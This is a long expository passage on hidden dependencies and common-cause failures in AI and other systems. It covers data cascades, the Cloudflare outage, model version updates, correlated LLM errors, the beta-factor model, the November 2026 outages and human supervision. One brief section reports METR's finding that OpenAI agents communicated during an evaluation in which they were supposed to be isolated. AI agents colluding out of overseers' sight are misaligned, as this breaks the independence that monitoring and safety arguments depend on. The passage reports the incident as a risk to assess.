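*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports mid-2020 interviews with 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, credit and landslide warnings in India, the United States and several African countries. It defines a data cascade as a series of compounding harmful effects from a data problem. Of the participants, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a given project.

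The most common trigger, which 54.7 percent reported, was contact with the physical world. Eye-disease models trained on clean images failed on images with specks of dust. When wind and rain moved traffic cameras slightly, the software stopped detecting violations. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years.

A lack of expertise in the field of use came next (43.4 percent). One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and learned that its data left out most of the attacks only when patrollers disputed the predictions. The others were conflicting incentives (32.1 percent) and poor documentation between organisations (20.8 percent). Even small details in documentation could matter. One team saved a large part of a marine dataset because somebody had noted the time of a lunch break.

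The figures are self-reported. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and chose fields where data are scarce, so 92 percent is not an estimate for AI projects in general. But the study shows why ordinary testing missed these problems. Participants judged their data by the accuracy of the whole system, and accuracy on a clean test set does not change when a camera moves.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

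Data problems can also surface within minutes. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites, and on 18 November 2025 much of that traffic stopped for about three hours. Prince, its chief executive, published a detailed account the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025).

Cloudflare offers a machine-learning model that gives each request a bot score, which customers use to block automated visitors. The model reads a file listing its inputs, or features. A database query rebuilt this file every few minutes, and the network quickly copied it to every machine, because bot operators change their methods fast.

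The database splits its data across many machines. Users query tables in a part called "default", which collects the data from underlying tables in a part called "r0". Users already had implicit access to r0, but when they requested a list of columns, it included only those in default. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making the access explicit so that they could apply limits and permissions to individual users instead of one shared account. From then on, the list also included the columns in r0.

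The query that built the feature file selected columns by table name but did not filter by database name, which had not mattered until that morning. Now it also returned the columns of r0, and the duplicates went into the file as additional features. For speed, the bot software reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, and about 60 were in use. The new file exceeded this limit, the code could not handle the error, and the program that routed customers' traffic crashed. Visitors to the customers' sites saw error pages.

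The published numbers do not explain how the file exceeded the limit of 200 features. Prince describes the file as doubled in size in his summary and the rows as "more than doubling" in his detailed explanation, but twice the usual 60 features is only 120, and the number would have had to more than triple to exceed 200. The database may have returned some columns several times, or the file may have listed features that the model did not use, but Prince gives no row count. This matters because an engineer who had tested the software with 120 features would have concluded that it was safe.

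The permissions change reached the database's machines gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the database, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the change. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived and failed again, until every machine had the change and every file was bad. Internal errors seldom come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. There had been several large attacks recently, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

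They also started in the wrong place, working from 11:32 until 13:05 on a storage service that depended on the crashed program, because they had noticed the first symptom there. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had restored an earlier one across the network by 14:30. Most traffic then flowed again, but a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customers' control panel until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

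In Sculley's terms, the feature file had an unstable data dependency on the database's list of columns. The permissions change made that list more accurate, but the people who made the change had no reason to think about bots, and whoever wrote the query had assumed that the list would only ever cover one database. The software could simply have rejected the new file and kept the previous one, as the engineers eventually did by hand. Cloudflare has since promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users.

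Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic program, which kept running with the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, because their rules could not distinguish a missing score from a very suspicious one, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing. Prince considers the older program's effect smaller, which is probably right for customers as a whole. But the problem may have been harder to diagnose for a shop that blocked bots, because the program reported no error and the shop's own rules were refusing its customers.

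### Building on one version of a language model

A team that builds on a language model writes prompts (instructions in ordinary language), connects the model to tools and a store of documents, and often has a model grade the results. The team adjusts all of this until the results are good, and in the process adapts to behaviours of one model version that the developer never documented or promised to keep. A prompt tuned this way corrects for one particular version, like the £400 that the insurer's van model adds.

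The company Tursio sells software that turns questions about business data into database queries, making an average of 33 calls to language models per question. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model engineers had written them for. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2 to 3 percent of the tests failed when the same prompts were run on two newer models. The newer models sometimes left out the sorting when a question contained "over time", and mistook a column named TIMES_LATE for a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the next program could not read. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Some decline was to be expected on any other model, since Tursio had used these tests to develop the prompts for the old one.

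Automatic graders can change much more. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model version. One prompt asked only for a grade. The other was a rubric that had the model check whether the passage answered a list of questions.

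| What stayed the same | Change of model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursio's prompts | GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview | Tests passed | 100% | 97.3% |
| Direct grading prompt | GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Exact agreement with human grades | 55.80% | 35.63% |
| Rubric | GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Exact agreement with human grades | 38.95% | 45.06% |
| Rubric | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | Exact agreement with human grades | 47.87% | 15.15% |

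The table shows the results for one of two test collections. Moving to GPT-5 Mini made one grader worse and the other better, so the model's general quality does not by itself determine whether a grader improves. Some model families, such as Llama, improved steadily with both prompts. A company that used the direct prompt to monitor its own product would have seen its quality figures shift on the day of the update, although the product had not changed.

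An average can also hide losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7 percent of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for ways to predict such losses in small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the older models had each solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's, but none worked best for every task and every update. Large commercial models may behave differently, but until someone shows that they do, a team has to rerun its own cases after each update and compare the results one by one.

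The usual defence is to pin the version, which means requesting one dated model by name. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this where the provider allows it, along with a full run of the tests after even minor updates. But providers retire old versions, and a pinned application then stops working. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82 percent of these changes came after the shutdown date. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. In 94 percent of cases, the model's name was written into the program instead of a settings file.

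Not all of these applications had broken. Of the genuine late changes that Kim's coders examined, 40 percent were repairs, and another 45 percent looked like planned work. Some failures were silent. In one application, the code caught the error from the retired model and returned a constant, so the application labelled every photographed dog a golden retriever.

Teams that had built more on a model had to write more code to move off it. Applications that only used prompts typically needed 6 new lines, those with tools or agents 63, those with document retrieval 155, and those with a specially trained version of the model 693. Longer notice seems to help teams move before a shutdown. About 13 percent of the moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, came after the shutdown, compared with 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. The comparison is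 imperfect because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged people to plan.

Teams now also connect AI agents to one another. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), a literature survey, finds entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers in these systems too. For example, one agent may use another's intermediate output without any agreed format, so changing the prompt of the agent that produces the output can disrupt the agent that uses it.

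### Tracing the dependencies

The search can begin with lineage records, which show what data, code and models went into each dataset and model version. Sculley and colleagues describe a system in which engineers annotate every data source and input, and automated checks confirm that no annotation is missing and trace the whole dependency tree. For a language model, the record should contain the exact version and every place where the model's name occurs. In Kim's sample, 26 percent of the changes touched three or more files.

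Lineage records omit data that moves outside the tools that keep them, such as a spreadsheet sent by email. They also show that two parts are connected, but not what assumptions the connection depends on. At Cloudflare, a complete record would have linked the feature file to the list of columns, but would not have shown the assumption that each column would appear once. It is therefore worth recording the receiving part's requirements beside each link (the number of rows, the units, the permitted range, the frequency) and having a program check them whenever new data arrive.

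Access logs work in the other direction, from an output to the people and programs that read it. They are the best way to find undeclared consumers, though restricting access is even more effective because every consumer then needs permission. The logs are of little use if everyone reads through one shared account, as users of Cloudflare's database did. They miss an annual report if they cover only the past three months. They also record only direct readers, so if finance copies the write-off scores into its own database, the log shows finance but not the others who use the copy.

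Engineers can find out what a model relies on by removing one input at a time. Retraining the model without an input shows whether that input was worth having, and Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly to clear out useless inputs. To learn what will happen when an input fails, engineers can instead blank it in the finished model. With a language model, the nearest equivalent is to swap in the new version and read every answer that changed.

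Both tests can miss inputs that stand in for each other. The model may perform well when either input is removed but fail when both are, and checking every pair of 60 inputs takes 1,770 tests. Average accuracy can also hide a dependency. In the invented bank, removing the input for the share of transfers to new accounts would have made little difference to average accuracy, so the engineers might have recorded it as minor. If they had raised this share for all transfers at once and counted the referrals, they would have found the sudden change.

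The last method is to ask, for each output, who would notice if it were wrong tomorrow, how they would notice and how soon. This finds people who read a number off a screen and leave no trace in a log. It also exposes outputs that nobody checks. As with interviews for a control structure, people cannot report a coupling they do not expect. Switching an output off briefly, with notice, gives better evidence, but it reveals only the people who needed the output while it was off, and it would be too dangerous on a hospital ward.

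None of these methods is very good at finding loops that run through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment companies whose models both predict share prices. A fault in one model changes what its company buys, which moves the prices that the other model learns from. Neither company's lineage records include the other, and neither company would think to ask the other who would notice a change.

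## Finding shared causes: suppliers, similar models and interacting agents

Lineage records show what passes from one part of a system to another. Supposedly independent parts can also fail together when nothing passes between them, because they depend on the same power supply, the same vendor or the same misleading evidence. Engineers call the event or shared part that makes them fail a common cause. It does most harm to backups and double checks, which people add on the assumption that they won't all fail at once.

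### The beta factor

Suppose a software company runs three automatic checkers on its new code, and a fault gets through only if all three miss it. Each checker misses 1 percent of faults. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one checker doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the company can multiply the three rates to find that one fault in a million gets through.

Nuclear engineers have corrected this kind of sum since the 1970s with the beta-factor model. The model divides each checker's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that defeat all the checkers together, and the rest affects each checker separately. If one checker misses a fault with probability q, then all n of them miss it with a probability of about

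P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and three checkers, this gives 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. Because a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, all three checkers are about a thousand times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed per million if independent | Faults missed per million if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
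| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The third checker adds almost nothing here, and a fourth would waste money. Reducing β to 0.01 would lower the figure for three checkers to about 100 per million, so the company should find out what its checkers have in common before it buys another.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every checker, whereas a real one might defeat two out of three. It also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of failures, but a company that uses language models as checkers will rarely have such records, so it has to measure β itself. It can plant 10,000 known faults and run all three checkers on them. If each checker misses 100 faults, including 10 that all three miss, β is about 0.1.

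Even if n tests find no joint misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To support a claim of one in a million, the company would need to plant about 3 million faults and find no joint misses. Such claims nearly always come from multiplying the separate miss rates instead, which assumes that the misses are independent.

### Twenty-seven programs

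In 1986, Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, and John Knight tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

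Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students worked separately, but some inputs were harder for all of them, much as outbreak days were harder for both of the hospital's safeguards. The same can happen to the three checkers. Suppose they miss only obscure faults, which make up a tenth of all faults, and each checker misses one in ten of those. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000 faults, which is a hundred times the rate if their misses were independent. The size of the effect depends on the task, so Knight and Leveson's factor of ten may not apply to another system.

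### Language models make the same mistakes

AI researchers usually call this concern algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that firms sharing a hiring algorithm can hire worse employees overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2022 whether shared components lead different systems to reject the same people.

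*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

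On Helm, two models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, chance agreement would be 12.7 percent, and the average was 42.3 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that people would also choose. But whatever the reason for the agreement, it is a problem for a company that uses one model to check another.

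Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were both accurate. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than the average. Buying from two companies therefore brings less variety than expected, particularly for a buyer who picks the best model from each. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

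Other researchers have reached similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. If the models had guessed, the most popular wrong answer to a question would have attracted about 23 percent of them. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. The test itself was sometimes at fault, though according to the study this was exceptional. Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions and models of about 2024. It gives no reason to expect newer models to differ more from one another, but a particular pair would have to be measured again to find out.

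### When one model checks another

Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions, each with three wrong options, and gets 100 wrong. Model B, which is equally accurate, answers the same questions, and a person reviews every question on which the two disagree. If their errors are independent, B is wrong on 10 of A's 100 errors and picks the same wrong option as A on about 3, which the person never sees. Now suppose B is wrong on half of A's errors, because the same questions are hard for both, and picks A's option 60 percent of the time when it is, as on Helm. The person then misses 30 errors. B is still worth having because it exposes the other 70, but a company that assumed independent errors would have claimed 97.

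Automatic graders have a related fault. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked the wrong answers it shared with them as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. They recommend calibrating every pair of model and judge against known answers. The sample has to include cases on which the two models agreed, because teams tend to review only disagreements, which can't reveal shared mistakes.

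### The case for one good model

A drawback of using different models is that the second-best model makes more mistakes than the best. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models ranked 60 applicants for 30 firms. Firms hired the strongest applicants when each used one of the newest models, although those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. However, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because those who received offers had many to choose from.

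The results change if each firm simply interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. With 20 different language models, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

An organisation that standardises also has only one model to test and one set of updates to follow. Whether standardising is wise depends largely on how much damage simultaneous failures would do. A chain of shops that forecasts its sales can judge the forecasts by their total losses over the year, so it should probably use the most accurate model in every shop. The invented bank, which stops if every transfer becomes doubtful in the same hour, may do better with several mediocre models.

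### Dependence on suppliers

Two models that make different errors may still stop working at the same time if they run in the same building. On 20 October 2026 a power problem at one Google Cloud data centre in London affected 38 services. According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), it disrupted the banking apps of Revolut and Lloyds, video links to courts, and deliveries. The courts and banks depended on the same power supply, but a court that drew its own control structure would have had no reason to include a bank.

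Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, describes a worldwide disruption of Anthropic's Claude on 2 June 2026, following another notable one in March. Errors affected several models, the interface that other companies' software uses, and the coding tool. A customer that had planned to fall back from one Claude model to another could therefore have lost both. Running the same model through a different host protects against some outages, but not against mistakes in the model itself.

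A provider's retirement of a model is a shared cause of failure with a published date. It can stop the main system and the backup at the same moment if both were built from the same code.

The shared supplier that causes a failure may have nothing to do with AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the computers crashed because the update referred to a 21st input when the installed software supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Marcus's *Don't look up* lists airlines, banks, retailers and media outlets among those affected. An inventory of models and datasets would not have included CrowdStrike, so the search for shared causes should cover every program that can update itself on the machines the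 system needs.

A buyer can ask the supplier of each backup the same questions. Which company hosts it, and in which region? Which base model does it use? Who else can change it, and do changes reach the main system and the backup on the same day? Some suppliers will refuse to answer, and then it is safer to assume that the dependence is shared.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations had serious outages. The accounts from Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are detailed enough to show how backup arrangements can spread a failure.

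Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems that carry traffic to services such as email and Teams, its chat and meeting program. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna called them "independent and heterogeneous", according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). If one has trouble, many services can move to the other. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams automatically moved to the gateway that also supported Exchange Online, the company's email service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's full report. About 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, while El Cronista attributes it to maintenance.

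Nothing went wrong for about fifteen hours. Then American traffic reached its daily peak and triggered a defect that had been on the servers for more than three months. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had begun rolling out in July. The company's load tests had missed it because they concentrated on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. In Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, Lamanna explains that over the next two hours, as servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their requests to the remaining ones, which then hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

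The servers were backups for one another, but for this defect β was close to 1. Teams and several other services could move off the faulty gateway, but Exchange Online could not. Moving Teams protected it but put its traffic on the path that email depended on, so the gateways were no longer independent when independence was needed. Safeguards that should have kept the parts of the gateway separate also failed, which Lamanna attributed to a separate issue. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, and the disruption lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* notes that the tools connecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants to Microsoft 365 also returned errors. An assistant meant to search a customer's email was therefore of little use that day, even if its model was running well.

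On 13 November the FAA stopped departures across the United States. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the agency's telecommunications network, had been installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Older equipment on the network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

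The parties disagree about the cause. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, blamed improper configuration and bad installation when he described a preliminary analysis to a House subcommittee. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports his testimony that the technician had tried and failed to install the device in October. On the second attempt, Bedford said, the main fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, and he forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over the backup copper line. L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, compounded by the change from copper to fibre. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, said in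 the first days that the device was working as intended. Bedford and L3Harris could both be partly right, since a forced installation might expose an incompatibility that a normal one would not.

Whoever is right, work at one remote site disrupted most of the country's control centres, and Bedford says the flood began on the backup line. The FAA had already had trouble with redundancy on a smaller scale in September 2025, when both of Dallas's main airports stopped for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* cites an American Airlines executive who said the FAA had told the airline that two cables were cut, affecting the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the redundancy worked.

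Workday, which provides personnel software, had its outage during a test of its disaster-recovery site. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* quotes the company's message to customers, which said that services at that site had suddenly linked to the production databases. Workday then shut customers out while it checked the data. A test plan for such a site should include a check that the site is separate from production before the recovery exercise starts.

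User reports can exaggerate how many organisations have failed. On 16 November customers of four American banks complained of problems. JPMorgan Chase found a software bug in its systems and said other banks could see delays on transactions involving Chase. U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026). Some of the complaints about other banks may therefore have been about transactions delayed by the failure at Chase.

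### Whether hurried patching was a common cause

AI tools have made it much quicker to find security flaws, so organisations have had to install many more patches. Several experts and US officials suggested that this rush of patches caused the outages. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security firm Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities addressed by Microsoft that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

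The operators' accounts of the two best-documented outages give little support for this. Microsoft released its fix gradually over several weeks, months before the failure, and had not said what the fix was for. The FAA's contractor was replacing a copper line due for retirement. Microsoft also said AI agents had played no part, and Bedford said the day after the ground stop that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although investigators had not yet found the cause. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports both statements.

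It is unproven that patches for flaws found with AI caused the whole cluster of recent outages. HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure of one of the National Security Agency's internal networks to patching. The patching followed an alert about PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped to find flaws. But Clayton also told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. According to Inc. Russia, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public evidence that such patches had caused them all.

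The same is true of the main alternative explanation. In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, Hanna and Muldowney blame years of neglected maintenance and the loss of staff who understood the old systems. They expect that private companies will never publish enough for anyone to find out the cause.

Hurried patching could become a shared cause of failure in future. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that as Chicago's chief information officer he would let other organisations try a patch first, and argues that attackers now move too fast for this. When organisations install a patch at different times, a bad one harms those that install it early, and the rest can learn from their problems. If they all install it within hours, it can harm all of them at once, including companies that were supposed to be one another's backups.

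### Agents that people assume to be separate

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files or placing orders, with little supervision. Companies often run many copies of an agent and treat them as separate workers. Suppose a shop has five copies vote on each refund and pays if at least three approve. All five read the same customer record, so one wrong entry can change every vote. If they also share a notes file, later copies may read what earlier ones concluded. The manager takes a vote of five to nil as strong evidence, but the votes may not be independent.

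Different companies' agents can also affect one another through a market or a website, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. The drawing should therefore show everything each agent can read or change, even if nobody meant it to be used for communication.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another during an evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. A safety argument that multiplies such agents' failure rates, or treats their reports as independent evidence, depends on their isolation. Someone has to test that isolation while the agents are running and compare their logs, because a coordinated action may look harmless in any single agent's log.

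Outside firms that test AI systems are suppliers too. Meta and Google each had a test incident in 2026 that involved the same testing firm. This does not establish that the firm was at fault, but any laboratory that shares a tester with others should ask which parts of the test environment it also shares. A regulator who receives two reassuring reports from one tester should find out how much of the work was common to both.

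## Checking what human supervision depends on

An organisation worried that its models will make the same mistakes often adds a person to check the output. That person can fail because of the model, or at the same time as it, as the hospital's nurses did on outbreak days. An assessor therefore has to find out what the human check depends on, as with any other backup.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

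Taking over requires skills that operators don't practise by watching. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long time only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. Staying attentive is also difficult, and Bainbridge cited studies in which even motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it.

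A more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to catch, but it can also make human checking worse, because the checker rarely sees a mistake. Suppose a person checks 20 of a model's decisions an hour, and the model makes one mistake in 1,000. She sees a mistake about every 50 hours. If the model improves to one mistake in 10,000, she sees one about every 500 hours, or roughly every three months of full-time work.

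When conditions shift, these problems occur together. A model is likely to do worst on cases unlike its training data, so after months of easy cases the person supervising it suddenly receives many hard ones. The information that person relies on may also be worse. In the invented bank, the same shared input that filled the reviewers' queue also gave honest transfers low confidence scores. If their manager had told them to keep up with all 20,000 transfers an hour, each reviewer would have had about two seconds per case. The team's record on ordinary days would have been a poor guide to its performance that morning.

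### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo travelling at about 44 miles an hour. Uber's software was driving, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. These times come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

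| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
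| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round it; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as something that had just appeared. Its designers had also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's trainers taught operators to watch for such pedestrians and operators met them routinely.

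By 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies so that a false alarm would not make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but no alarm sounded when it began. When the pause ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

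The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

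Volvo had built collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. It would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, also found on a closed track that the standard car either missed a dummy or slowed significantly. Very little extra time would have been enough, since Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car, according to a police calculation cited in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent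 Systems* (Macrae, 2022).

On paper the car had several safeguards, but each relied on another:

- The one-second pause relied on the operator to notice the emergency and act.
- With Volvo's braking off, the car relied on Uber's software, which in some respects was less capable of avoiding a collision, and on the operator.
- About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator, who took notes in the passenger seat. It relied on a tablet to make note-taking easy enough for the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use it.
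- Managers could have watched recordings from a camera facing the operator, but they seldom did so unless somebody reported a possible offence. The person best placed to report phone use had been the second operator.

The last of these couplings is easy to miss, because a manager who removed the second operator to put more cars on the road would have had no obvious reason to think about camera recordings.

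Uber later showed that most of this was avoidable. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, restored the second operator, and installed a camera system that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

### The moral crumple zone

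The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold someone responsible for an automated system over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. A column in The Observer gives the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and Uber's operator as examples.

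The term fits Uber's operator only in part. She broke a rule against using phones, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and in the eleven months to February 2018 the company had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule. A more careful replacement would have had the same monotonous job.

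Assessors can look for moral crumple zones before an accident by asking, for each hazard, who would get the blame and whether that person could have prevented the loss. AI companies may create more moral crumple zones. Kroll and colleagues argue that many current approaches to AI safety pass responsibility to front-line developers and users.

### Evidence on lost skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors get worse at a task after using AI for it. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent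 of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after.

The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but the study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Every clinic introduced the software, so there was no comparison group, and the patients before and after were different people. The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is a short time to lose a well-practised skill, but it is long enough to get used to the software pointing things out, which would be a problem of attention more than of ability. A clinic could distinguish between these explanations by having some doctors work regularly without the software and tracking everyone's unaided results for a year or more.

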